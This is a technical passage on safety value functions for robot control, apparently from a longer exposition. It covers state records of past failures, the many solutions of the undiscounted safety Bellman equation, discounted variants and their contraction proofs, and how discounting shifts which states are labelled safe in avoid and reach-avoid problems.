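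A designer can also use the flag when a failure leaves no physical damage. Setting the margin to −1 whenever the flag is on makes every later safety value negative, so the value function reflects the past failure. Using the running minimum as the margin has the same effect and also records how severe the worst failure was.

Making the failure set B absorbing achieves this without a flag, because the robot in the model never leaves B. But the model then no longer describes what happens after a failure. The real robot may still be moving, and a value function trained this way can't help it recover.

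Some safety rules concern a sequence of events instead of a single state. For example, a robot that has handled waste must not enter a clean room until someone has washed it. Neither handling waste nor entering the room is a failure by itself. Adding a "contaminated" bit to the state turns the rule into an ordinary failure set, which contains the states where the robot is in the clean room with the bit on.

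*RECREG* (2026) handles rules that can be checked with a finite amount of memory. It combines the system's state with that of an automaton, then estimates the probability of breaking the rule within a fixed number of steps if a backup policy takes over after the proposed action. The action passes the check if this estimate is at or below a chosen risk level.

### The price of each record

A record makes the state space larger. Suppose a system has four state variables and a grid uses 100 points for each. The grid then has 100 million states. The last column assumes that each running minimum or maximum also takes 100 values.

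| Record | What it preserves about failure | Number of grid states |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 100 million |
| Absorbing failure state | whether it happened | at most 100 million |
| Failure flag | whether it happened | 200 million |
| Counter from 0 to 3 | how often, up to three times | 400 million |
| Running minimum | depth of the worst one | 10 billion |
| Running minimum and best target margin | depth, and progress on the task | 1 trillion |

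The flag only doubles the size of the grid, but each continuous record adds a dimension to it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about six dimensions, so one or two records can take up a large share of the available dimensions. The decompositions for two objectives are valuable partly because they avoid this growth by replacing two continuous records with a switch and a few value functions on the original states.

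The designer can also store the running minimum coarsely. If the controller rounds each margin down to the nearest 0.5, the final running minimum is at most 0.5 too low, however long the run lasts, because it is the smallest margin rounded once. A remaining budget depends on the sum of the costs, so small rounding errors at each step can accumulate.

Neural networks can work without a grid, but their training data must still cover the different values of the record. Some of this data can be calculated from steps already recorded. The running minimum doesn't affect how the robot moves, so a learner can take one recorded step from x to x′, pair it with any earlier value of z and calculate the new value. This doesn't work for damaged brakes, because they change the next state. To learn what a damaged robot does at G, the learner needs examples of damaged robots, and a policy that rarely fails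 will produce few of them.

The robot must also be able to update the record after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose state includes the rewards it has collected must keep observing rewards in use, or estimate them with a model it learned in training. A robot that records margins must likewise keep measuring or estimating them. A simulator can compute the exact distance to every obstacle, but a real robot may have only a bumper that detects hard contact. If it scrapes an obstacle too lightly to trigger the bumper, the failure flag stays off and the controller uses the value for a robot that has never failed.

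## Why does the recursion need discounting?

Other functions besides the safety value satisfy the safety Bellman equation, so an algorithm that adjusts its values until they satisfy the equation can stop at a wrong answer. Discounting changes the equation so that only one function satisfies it. Reinforcement learning algorithms can then find that function, although it differs slightly from the safety value.

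### An equation with many solutions

In the four-state example, V = −5 in every state satisfies the equation. Every margin is at least −1, so the right-hand side is min{l(x), −5} = −5 everywhere. Any other constant at or below −1 also works. Akametalu and colleagues use constants like these to show that the undiscounted update is not a contraction, since a contraction has exactly one fixed point.

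Other solutions mix right and wrong values. Any number up to 3 satisfies the equation for G, and any number up to 1 satisfies the one for C. If we choose V(C) = 1 and V(G) = −2, then V(B) = min{−1, −2} = −2 and V(A) = min{2, max(−2, 1)} = 1. These values are correct for A and C, but the negative value at G wrongly classifies the open floor there as unsafe.

Value iteration ends at different solutions depending on where it starts:

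| Starting values | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = l | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 everywhere | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 everywhere | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Starting from zero leaves V(G) at 0 instead of 3, because min{3, 0} is 0 on every sweep.

Bellman equations for cumulative reward can also have more than one solution. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that for linear systems with n continuous state variables, the equation has at least (2n)!/(n!)² solutions, which is 6 for two variables and 20 for three.

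### The largest solution is the right one

Every wrong solution of the safety Bellman equation underestimates the safety value at some states and never overestimates it. Let W be any solution, and suppose there are finitely many actions. At each state x, the equation implies that W(x) is at most l(x) and that some action leads to a state where W is at least W(x). If we start at x and take such an action at every step, W never falls along the trajectory. Since l is at least W at every state, the minimum of l along this trajectory is at least W(x). The safety value at x is the largest such minimum over all trajectories from x, so it is at least W(x).

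This explains why starting from V = l works. Raising the value of a next state never lowers the result of an update, so values that start at or above the safety value stay at or above it. The margins start there because V(x) never exceeds l(x). The values can then only fall, and in a finite system they eventually stop at a solution. That solution must be the safety value, because it can't be lower and no solution is higher. Starting from 10 also works, because the first sweep lowers every value to the margin.

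A wrong solution therefore never marks a state where failure is unavoidable as safe, but it can still be useless. For example, a safety filter that used V = −5 everywhere would reject every action.

### Why a learner can't rely on the right start

A designer with a known model and an exact table of values can set the initial values to the safety margins and needs no discounting. But when a program learns from samples without discounting, a value estimate that falls too low may never rise back to the correct value.

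Suppose V(G) starts at 3, and each visit to G moves the value halfway to the right-hand side of the equation. On one visit, a faulty sensor reads the margin as 1 instead of 3. The right-hand side is then min{1, 3} = 1, so V(G) falls to 2. Every later reading is correct, but the right-hand side is now min{3, 2} = 2, so V(G) stays at 2 forever. If V(G) had risen to 5 by mistake, later visits would have brought it back toward 3, because the right-hand side can't exceed the margin.

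A neural network can make such errors without a faulty sensor, because an update that lowers the value of B can also lower the value of G. The designer could first train the network to match the margins, but wherever its values were still too low, later updates might not correct them.

A better model of the system causes the same difficulty. If someone clears space around the bay and the margin at C rises from 1 to 2, iterating from the old value gives min{2, 1} = 1, so the value stays at 1 and never reflects the extra room. Akametalu and colleagues point out that undiscounted iteration has to start again from the margins whenever the model changes.

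A deadline is one way to avoid the problem, because the value with no steps left is the margin, and the recursion determines all the other values from it. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains networks over a bounded horizon and doesn't need a discount factor to spread the values backward. The paper adds that discounting can still help in reach-avoid problems by providing a denser learning signal. The drawback of a deadline is that the value depends on the time left as well as the state, and it doesn't reflect any failure after the deadline.

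### Values that are only safe or unsafe

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the undiscounted equation and study its wrong solutions instead. They replace the margin with a yes-or-no label. With 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, which reverses their labels, the *binary Bellman equation* is

- s(x) = 0 if x is in the failure set
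- s(x) = max over actions of s(next state) otherwise

A state outside the failure set is safe if at least one action leads to a safe state. This equation also has several solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that one solution marks every state as unsafe, and that in every other solution, the states marked safe form a set that the system can stay in forever without failing but cannot enter from outside without failing first.

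The four-state example has four solutions. B is always unsafe, G and C can each have either label, and A must have the same label as C.

| States marked safe | Correct? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| G | no |
| A and C | no |
| A, C and G | yes |

The set containing only C is not a solution, because the robot can go from A to C without failing. A solution can therefore miss a safe region, but if it includes a state, it must also include every state from which the robot can reach that state without failing.

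A designer can use this property to rule out some wrong solutions. If we know that C is safe, any solution that agrees must also mark A as safe. But we can't infer anything about G from C, so the known safe states need to cover each separate region of interest.

Castellano and colleagues train a neural network on known safe states and on transitions that the network itself labels as unsafe. They repeat this until the labels agree with the equation. In their experience, the known safe states help stop the network from marking everything as unsafe. In tests on a pendulum with two state variables, their method caused fewer failures during training than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. However, the theorem covers functions that satisfy the equation at every state, while the algorithm checks only the states in its data.

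### Two ways to discount

An obvious way to discount the minimum is to multiply the margin at time t by γᵗ. Akametalu and colleagues explain why this doesn't work as intended for positive margins. The most distant moments determine the result, although discounting should make them matter less. If the robot stays at G and γ = 0.9, the discounted margins are 3, 2.7, 2.43 and so on. They approach zero, so the robot's value is 0 even though its margin is always 3.

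Negative numbers rise towards zero when multiplied by γᵗ, so the minimum becomes less likely to select later ones. Akametalu and colleagues therefore subtract an upper bound L from every margin, which makes all of them zero or negative. They discount the results, take the minimum and add L back:

Z(x) = max over policies of ( L + min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ × (l(x_t) − L) )

They call this the *minimum discounted reward*. Splitting off the first moment, as in the derivation of the safety Bellman equation, gives

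Z(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − γ) L + γ × max over actions of Z(next state) }

Each step back from a danger moves the danger's value a little closer to L. In the four-state example with L = 3 and γ = 0.9, B, C and G keep their true values of −1, 1 and 3. The value of A is min{2, 0.3 + 0.9 × 1} = 1.2 instead of 1, because the low value at C is one step away.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* deliberately leaves out the shift. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so a failure at any time still gives a negative value. The update, min{l(x), γ × best next value}, is also a contraction. But when the task is to avoid failure forever, every safe state has the value 0. In the example, A, C and G would all be 0, so a controller could no longer use the values to find the one with the most room.

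Fisac and colleagues put the discount factor into the recursion instead, in their *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ × min{ l(x), max over actions of V(next state) }

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present margin and the original update. At G with γ = 0.9, the equation is V(G) = 0.3 + 0.9 × min{3, V(G)}, whose only solution is V(G) = 3. The margin now contributes to every update, so it raises a value that is too low as well as limiting one that is too high. In the faulty sensor example, the right-hand side after the error is 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1 instead of 2, and V(G) gradually returns to 3.

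The table shows value iteration with this equation, starting from zero.

| Sweep | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.29 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| 44 | 1.09 | −1 | 0.99 | 2.97 |
| limit | 1.1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The limit for A is 1.1 instead of 1, so this equation also changes the value slightly. As γ approaches 1, both discounted equations approach the original.

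Discounting can also make the value function smoother. Wang and colleagues note that the undiscounted value over an infinite horizon can jump between neighbouring states. For example, a pencil balanced perfectly on its tip never falls, while one with the slightest tilt eventually does. If nothing can steady the pencil and falling counts as failure, the value is positive for the balanced pencil and negative for every tilted one. A smaller tilt delays the fall, and the minimum discounted reward gives a later fall less weight, so the value approaches that of the balanced pencil as the tilt shrinks. Akametalu and colleagues list this continuity among the advantages of their method. The drawback is that the discounted value can be positive even for a pencil that will eventually fall.

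### Why only one solution remains

We can show that the discounted safety update is a contraction by comparing any two bounded functions V and W before and after one update at a state x. Let D be the largest difference between V and W at any state.

1. At every possible next state, V and W differ by at most D.
2. The maximums over actions also differ by at most D. Suppose action a leads to the highest value of V. W is at most D lower at that same state, and the highest value of W is at least as high as that. The highest value of W is therefore at most D below the highest value of V, and swapping V and W gives the other direction.
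3. Taking the minimum with l(x) doesn't increase the difference. If both numbers are above l(x), both become l(x). If both are below it, neither changes. If l(x) lies between them, it replaces the higher one and brings them closer together.
4. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γD. The term (1 − γ) l(x) is the same for both functions, so it cancels.

The two updated functions therefore differ by at most γD at every state. The undiscounted update has only the first three steps, so it never increases the difference but may not shrink it. For example, the constant functions −5 and −6 stay 1 apart after every update.

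The proof for the minimum discounted reward is almost the same, but it multiplies by γ before taking the minimum. Both proofs still hold with a worst-case disturbance, because taking the minimum over disturbances also doesn't increase the largest difference between two value functions.

There is therefore at most one bounded solution. If there were two, the update would leave both unchanged, so the largest difference D between them would satisfy D ≤ γD. Since γ < 1, D must be 0. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a solution also exists, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting function. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies this theorem to a method that learns from recorded data.

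### From value iteration to neural networks

For value iteration, the error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a system whose position and speed had to stay inside a box. With discounting, starting from zero gave values within about 0.0003 of those reached by starting from the shifted margins. The undiscounted method failed when started from zero.

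The freedom to choose the initial guess can save computing time, though how much depends heavily on the problem. On the finest grid for the box problem, solving a coarser grid first cut the time from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. In a pursuit game with three state variables, the same method saved less than 1% on the finest grid, while reusing the solution for a similar pair of vehicles saved between 1% and 33%.

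*Tabular Q-learning* doesn't need a model. It stores a value Q(x, a) for every state and action, and after each observed step it moves that value part of the way toward the right-hand side of the discounted equation. Hsu and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid version converges to the correct discounted values with probability 1, and the safety version converges under similar conditions. The system must have finitely many states and actions, and the learner must keep trying every action in every state. The fraction of the way each value moves must also shrink over time. These fractions must add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct an error of any size, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variations average out. Moving 1/n of the way on the nth visit satisfies both conditions.

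Hsu and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table. The proof above concerns the largest error at any state, but training a network usually reduces an average error over sampled states, which can make the largest error grow. Suppose fitting the network doubles the largest difference between two value functions. With γ = 0.9, the update and the fit together could multiply that difference by 1.8, so repeated training might not converge.

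Even a unique solution can be wrong. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses the average value of the next state in its discounted equation for random outcomes. Averaging doesn't increase differences between value functions, so the update is still a contraction and has a unique solution. But that solution gives the icy ledge described earlier a value of 1 for every γ, although the true expected minimum is 0.

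### Is γ the chance that the episode continues?

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, repeat this interpretation. For a sum of rewards, it is exact. The system always collects the present reward r, and it collects the rest only if the episode continues, so the expected total is

(1 − γ) r + γ ( r + V(next state) ) = r + γ V(next state)

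The discounted safety Bellman equation has the same form. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends and the score is the current margin. Otherwise, the score is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state.

A short trajectory shows that this isn't the expected minimum of an episode with a random end. Suppose the margins are 1, then 2, then −1 forever, and γ = 0.9. Working backward, the recursion gives

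- third state: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1
- second state: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × min{2, −1} = −0.7
- first state: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −0.7} = −0.53

Now calculate the expected minimum directly. The episode ends at the first state with probability 0.1 and at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In both cases the lowest margin is 1. It reaches the third state with probability 0.81, and the lowest margin is then −1. The expected minimum is

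0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.62

The difference of 0.09 comes entirely from episodes that end at the second state. The recursion scores them as 2, although the system has already passed through a state with a margin of 1. This is the same error as in the icy ledge example, but here the chance event is the random end of the episode. As before, any error is an overestimate, and the recursion is exact if the margins never rise along the trajectory.

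Carrying the running minimum z makes the interpretation exact, as it did for random outcomes:

W(x, z) = (1 − γ) z + γ × max over actions of W(x′, min{z, l(x′)})

For the same trajectory, this equation gives −0.62. It is also the ordinary Bellman equation for a discounted sum with reward (1 − γ) z at each step. Standard reinforcement learning therefore applies directly, but the state has an extra variable.

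Solanki and colleagues object that Fisac and colleagues added the discount to the update ad hoc, without deriving it from a score for whole trajectories. They contrast this with the minimum discounted reward, which starts from such a score. The example supports their objection, because the most natural candidate for such a score, the expected minimum when the trajectory ends at a random time, gives a different number.

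The discounted safety Bellman equation does, however, correspond to a different trajectory score. For a single trajectory, we can rewrite it as

V(x₀) = min{ l(x₀), (1 − γ) l(x₀) + γ V(x₁) }

Applying this repeatedly gives the lowest value, over all stopping times T, of

(1 − γ) × [ l(x₀) + γ l(x₁) + ... + γᵀ⁻¹ l(x_{T−1}) ] + γᵀ l(x_T)

The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the margins up to time T. In the example, the average is 1 for T = 0, 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9 for T = 1, and 0.1 + 0.18 − 0.81 = −0.53 for T = 2. It stays at −0.53 for larger T, which matches the value from the recursion.

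So the discounted value is the lowest of the weighted averages of the margins up to each time, and large margins before a failure can partly offset the failure. If the second margin were 10 instead of 2, the value at the start would be 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.19, even though the failure is unavoidable. The expected minimum with a random end would still be −0.62. Earlier margins can't offset a failure in this way in the minimum discounted reward, which is the minimum of separate terms, one for each moment.

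### The price in speed

A discount factor γ close to 1 keeps the equation close to the original but weakens the contraction. The table shows how many sweeps value iteration may need to cut its error to a hundredth, and the weight γ¹⁰⁰ that remains after 100 steps.

| γ | Most sweeps needed | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 99% |

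These are upper limits. In the four-state example, G needs the full number of sweeps when the iteration starts from zero, because each sweep multiplies its error by exactly γ. When the iteration starts from V = l, all four states reach their final values in one sweep for any γ.

Shorter time steps also slow convergence. If the designer halves the time step but keeps the same discounting per second, the new discount factor is the square root of the old one, which doubles the upper bound on the number of sweeps.

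A high discount factor also makes it harder to tell when the iteration has finished. Akametalu and colleagues stopped when no value changed by more than 0.001 in a sweep. They also give the rule that the remaining error is at most the size of the next change divided by 1 − γ. If the next change is 0.001, the error is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9 but could be as large as 10 at γ = 0.9999.

A common compromise is to start training with a lower γ and raise it gradually. Hsu and colleagues do this, and Chen and colleagues raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 when they train a discounted method for comparison. The contraction allows each solution to serve as a good starting point for the next γ. But the final stage still converges at the slow rate of the highest γ, and Solanki and colleagues note that the guarantee disappears without discounting. Chen and colleagues attribute this tension to using one parameter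 for both stability and accuracy, and propose a multi-step update with a separate parameter for each.

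## Does the discounted value still mark the right states as safe?

The discounted safety Bellman equation has only one solution, but that solution can be positive at a state where failure is unavoidable. Suppose a robot is sliding down a chute towards a pit, and no action can stop it. The margin is 2 everywhere in the chute and −1 in the pit, where the robot stays. Every state in the chute therefore has an undiscounted safety value of −1.

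The discounted value is also −1 in the pit. One step before the pit, the equation gives (1 − γ) × 2 + γ × (−1) = 2 − 3γ. Each further step back multiplies the difference from 2 by γ, so the value n steps before the pit is

2 − 3γⁿ

At γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −0.70 one step before the pit, −0.43 at two steps, −0.19 at three and 0.03 at four. A robot four or more steps away therefore appears safe.

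### How a distant failure disappears

The discounted value is the lowest weighted average of the margins up to any time. In this example, the pit has a weight of γⁿ and the chute has the remaining 1 − γⁿ. As the pit gets further away, its weight shrinks and the average approaches 2.

The same problem occurs with the braking car that starts 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. With γ = 0.9 per half-second step, its discounted value at the start is 0.03, although the car can't avoid the wall. The table shows how far each error extends.

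| γ | Steps before the pit at which the value turns positive | Distance beyond which a car at 20 m/s has a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 19.97 m |
| 0.99 | 41 | 24.45 m |
| 0.9999 | 4,055 | 24.99 m |
| no discounting | never | 25 m |

At γ = 0.9, a safety filter that allowed every state with a positive value would let the car get about 5 metres too close. The filter would start braking when a crash was already unavoidable.

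With discounting, the size of the margins matters as well as their sign. If the margin in the chute were 20, the value one step before the pit would be 20 − 21 × 0.9 = 1.1, so even the last state before the failure would look safe. Capping the margins at 0.5 would keep the value negative up to ten steps before the pit, but a margin of 20 would then count the same as one of 0.5. Without discounting, neither change would affect which states have a positive value.

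The discounted value is never below the safety value, so any error is optimistic. This is because the discounted equation averages the present margin with the smaller of that margin and the best next value, and this average can't be lower than the smaller number. Safe states therefore keep their positive values, but a state from which failure is unavoidable can also get a positive value and be wrongly marked as safe.

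Raising γ lowers the discounted value towards the safety value. If a system has finitely many states and none has a safety value of exactly zero, some γ below 1 gives the discounted value the right sign in every state. But no single γ works for chutes of every length.

### Raising γ during training

A γ very close to 1 would reduce these errors, but Hsu and colleagues found that starting with a γ as high as 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and kept their neural network from learning the value function well. One of their schedules instead starts at 0.8 and halves the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of the training run, up to a limit of 0.999999.

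With this schedule, the value on the chute would turn positive 2 steps back from the pit at first, then 4, 8 and 17 steps back. Each halving of the gap roughly doubles the distance at which the failure still makes the value negative, up to about 405,000 steps at the final γ.

Early in training, a low γ lets the program learn about nearby failures quickly. Later stages extend the correct labels to states further from failure. If the designer stops the schedule early, safety values will still be too optimistic because they do not yet reflect distant failures.

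### Bounds on the true boundary

Akametalu and colleagues give two thresholds for their minimum discounted reward, Z, with the true boundary of the safe set between them, rather than treating zero as the exact boundary. In the chute, with an upper limit of L = 2 on the margins, Z is 2 − 3γⁿ, the same as before. With L = 3, the pit contributes 3 − 4γⁿ, which is already positive three steps before the pit when γ = 0.9. Setting L higher than necessary therefore makes the error worse.

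Their lower threshold is zero. Discounting can only raise Z above the safety value, so a state with a negative Z is either already in the failure set or cannot avoid entering it.

The upper threshold requires a limit N on the number of steps before the system reaches its worst moment. If the system fails, its margin at that moment is at most zero. After the shift and the discounting, that moment contributes at most

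L × (1 − γᴺ)

A state with a higher Z must therefore be safe. Between the two thresholds, Z doesn't settle the question.

Suppose L = 2 and N = 10. The upper threshold is 1.30 at γ = 0.9 and 0.19 at γ = 0.99. A robot resting in the bay with a margin of 1 has Z = 1, so we can certify its state as safe only at γ = 0.99. For a state ten steps before the pit, Z is 0.95 at γ = 0.9, which leaves the state undecided, and −0.71 at γ = 0.99, which correctly marks it as unsafe.

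Akametalu and colleagues tested the bounds on the box problem described earlier. The position had to stay between 0 and 4 and the velocity between −3 and 3, and the controller could accelerate by up to 2 in either direction. They used continuous discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and assumed that the worst moment came within 2 units of time, which is long enough because this system can stop from its highest permitted speed in 1.5 units. The upper thresholds were 18% and 33% of L, respectively. The two thresholds bracketed the exact safe set at both rates, more tightly at 0.1.

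The designer can use the upper threshold to make a filter cautious, but this requires a reliable N. The threshold also rejects safe states with small margins. For example, at γ = 0.9, a robot that could stay in the bay forever would fail the test because its margin of 1 is below 1.30.

### Why the reach-avoid value is too cautious

Discounting has the opposite effect on the reach-avoid problem. With positive numbers meaning success, the equation that Hsu and colleagues use is

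V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ l(x), r(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ r(x), max over actions of V(next state) } }

Here r(x) is the target margin, and the term with weight 1 − γ is the score if the task ended now. Ending early helps a robot that only has to avoid failure, because nothing can go wrong afterwards, but it hurts a robot that also has to reach a target, because it loses the chance to get there.

Suppose a robot is n steps from its target in a wide corridor. The target margin is 1 at the target and −1 elsewhere, and the safety margin is always 3. The robot can reach the target from any distance, but the discounted value is −1 + 2γⁿ, which at γ = 0.9 is positive only up to 6 steps away. The limit rises to 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,931 at γ = 0.9999.

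Hsu and colleagues prove that this error is always cautious. For any γ below 1, every state with a successful value is in the true reach-avoid set, and raising γ never makes a successful state unsuccessful. The proof relies on the fact that ending now can't score higher than having the choice between ending now and continuing. Giving more weight to the equation's term for ending now therefore can't raise the value.

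They also prove that the subset approaches the full reach-avoid set as γ approaches 1, provided that the full set contains more than a boundary and the undiscounted value is not constant over any region where it equals zero. Hsu and colleagues count a value of zero as success. If a whole region had that value, even slight discounting could make the value negative throughout the region, and the subset would never include it.

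They illustrated the theorem with their moving point and three obstacles, using an 81-by-241 table. At low γ, the successful region extended only a short way from the target. As γ rose, it grew towards the true boundary but never crossed it. A neural network gave similar results but made some errors near the boundary, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it applies only to the exact solution of the equation.

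With this theorem, a designer can stop training early and still have a cautious answer. The designer could also use it for avoidance by choosing a target in which the system can stay safe forever. For the car, the target could be any state in which it is at rest outside the wall. If the car can reach such a state without crashing, it can stay safe by not moving again.

This method can reject safe states. For example, the target margin might be 1 at rest and −1 otherwise. A car at 28 metres per second needs seven half-second steps to stop, so at γ = 0.9 its value would be negative even if the wall were a kilometre away. The method would also reject systems that can stay safe only by moving, such as an aeroplane, unless the designer could specify a safe flight pattern as the target.

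### Keeping the sign

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, published in July 2026, removes the sign error by multiplying each margin by its discount without shifting it. For avoidance, the value is

W(x) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ l(x_t) )

The paper takes this kind of value from Choi and colleagues (2021) and derives a one-step update for it. Its proofs are for reaching a set but, according to the paper, carry over to avoiding one with the appropriate changes of sign and optimisation.

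Because the discounts are positive, a trajectory's score is negative if and only if the trajectory enters the failure set, whatever γ is.

Splitting the trajectory after a short time σ gives the update, much as it does for the safety Bellman equation. With a continuous discount rate λ, the update multiplies the value at the end of σ by e^(−λσ). Each update shrinks the difference between any two guesses at the value function by at least this factor, and it leaves W unchanged, so W is its unique fixed point.

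In the chute, W is −γⁿ at n steps before the pit. With γ = 0.9, the original discounted value turned positive four steps before the pit, but W is −0.66 there. W is also about −0.66 at 41 steps with γ = 0.99, and about −0.67 at 4,055 steps with γ = 0.9999.

There is an exception for avoidance when the controller has infinitely many actions. If it can delay failure for any finite time but not forever, it can bring the value arbitrarily close to zero, even though every policy eventually fails. This can't happen in a deterministic system with finitely many states, because a long enough delay would repeat a state, and the controller could then repeat that loop forever.

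The paper tests the update by training neural networks on exact simulations of two systems. In one, a controller has to bring a position and a speed into a small circular target. The learned values closely matched a solution computed on a grid. But this system can reach the target from anywhere given unlimited time, so the test has no boundary between success and failure to check.

In the other, a car that moves at constant speed and has a limited turning rate must avoid a circular region. At some positions outside the region, the car is already too close to turn away. The paper compares the learned boundary with an undiscounted solution computed over a long horizon. The sizes of the values differ, but the boundaries nearly coincide. This supports the theory, although the paper shows the agreement in a plot and doesn't count the states with the wrong sign.

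According to the paper, earlier work had either a contraction or exact signs, but not both with a Bellman equation. But *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had already combined them for systems that move in discrete steps, with a method that also allows for a worst-case disturbance. The newer paper's more specific contribution is to connect the update to a Hamilton-Jacobi equation in continuous time.

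### What happens to the distance from failure

When the system has to avoid failure forever, W has the correct signs but is 0 in every safe state, so it cannot show which safe states stay further from failure. Li, Lee and colleagues prove the same result for their equation when there is no target.

A safety filter can still use W to reject actions that lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. But it can't use W to detect that the system is approaching the edge of the safe set.

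Akametalu and colleagues rejected the unshifted form because the most distant moments decide its minimum. Their shift keeps information about the margin, but it can give a distant failure a positive value.

There is no choice of shift that avoids both problems. Suppose we pull distant margins towards some number c, by replacing the margin at time t with

c + γᵗ ( l(x_t) − c )

If c is positive, the value of a failure far enough ahead becomes positive, as happens with c = L. If c is negative, the values of distant safe moments become negative, so every state looks unsafe. Only c = 0 preserves every sign, but it reduces the score of every safe trajectory to zero.

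A deadline changes this, because discounting stops at a finite time. With ten steps left and γ = 0.9, a robot staying at G has a value of 3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.05, and one staying in the bay has 0.35. The robot with more room still has the higher value, but the values also depend on the time left and don't account for failures after the deadline.

The value for doomed states also becomes harder to interpret. At γ = 0.9, a collision of depth 1 on the next step gives −0.9, while one of depth 10 thirty steps ahead gives −0.42. A controller that maximised W would choose the deeper collision because it comes later. That choice might be right if the delay gave a person time to help, but W doesn't account for whether anyone is able to intervene.

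Numerical errors can bring back the optimistic labels. Suppose the computed values are so inaccurate that a designer has to treat anything above −0.01 as zero. A pit with a margin of −1 is then missed if it is at least 44 steps away for γ = 0.9, or 459 steps for γ = 0.99. These distances are still about eleven times as long as with the discounted safety Bellman equation.

Li, Lee and colleagues saw a related effect in a reach-avoid test with two state variables. In theory, the reach-avoid set is the same for every γ, but the sets they computed differed somewhat. They suggest that a small γ made γᵗ hard to distinguish from zero. So there is still a reason to use a high γ, even though the theorem about signs is exact.

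### Reach-avoid values with exact signs

Multiplying margins by their discounts works better when the system has a target. Li, Lee and colleagues score a trajectory by

max over t ≥ 0 of min{ γᵗ r(x_t), lowest γˢ l(x_s) for s from 0 to t }

With a single controller, the corresponding equation is

V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ r(x), γ × max over actions of V(next state) } }

In the wide corridor, this gives γⁿ. The value is positive at every distance because the score includes margins only until the robot arrives, and a successful robot arrives after finitely many steps.

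Discounting also gives a robot that can't complete its task a reason to keep avoiding failure. In the four-state example, suppose G is the target and the gap isn't available. The undiscounted reach-avoid value is −1 both at B, where the robot has failed, and at C, where it can never reach the target but can stay safe. With discounting, the value is still −1 at B but rises to 0 at C.

Discounting also discourages delay. In the earlier two-state system, the controller could stay at 0 forever because moving later scored the same as moving now. With discounting, moving to 1 immediately scores γ, while waiting one step first scores only γ². *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that policies derived from a discounted value of this kind tend to reach the target quickly.

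But the preference for speed can make the robot choose a route that passes closer to an obstacle. Suppose one route passes an obstacle with a margin of 0.5 after one step and reaches the target after two. Another keeps a margin of at least 1 but takes ten steps. If the target margin is 1, then at γ = 0.9 the short route scores 0.45 and the long one 0.35, so the robot takes the short route. At γ = 0.99 the scores are 0.495 and 0.90, so it takes the long one. Both routes are safe if the model is exact, but γ determines how much margin the robot gives up to save time.

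*Reach-avoid Verification Based on Convex Optimization* (2022) removes the margin. It gives each moment a score of 1 if the system is in the target and 0 otherwise, then discounts the score over time. The value is positive exactly when the system reaches the target safely, and its size depends only on the arrival time. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.48 means the system arrives after seven steps, but it doesn't measure how close the system comes to failure on the way.

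### Reading guarantees from the value

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) uses the discounted value's mixture of time and margin to give guarantees about both. Suppose no target margin exceeds 1, γ = 0.99, and a state has a value of at least 0.5. The discounted target margin at arrival must then be at least 0.5, which is possible only within 68 steps. Every discounted safety margin on the way must also be at least 0.5, and the actual margins can't be lower than the discounted ones. The system can therefore reach the target within 68 steps while keeping a safety margin of at least 0.5.

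A negative value limits how long any policy can avoid failure. If the value is at most −0.5 and the target margin is never below −1, every policy must enter the failure set by step 69. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted target margin stays above −0.5 from that step on, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just below 0.5. Missing the target therefore can't explain a value that low.

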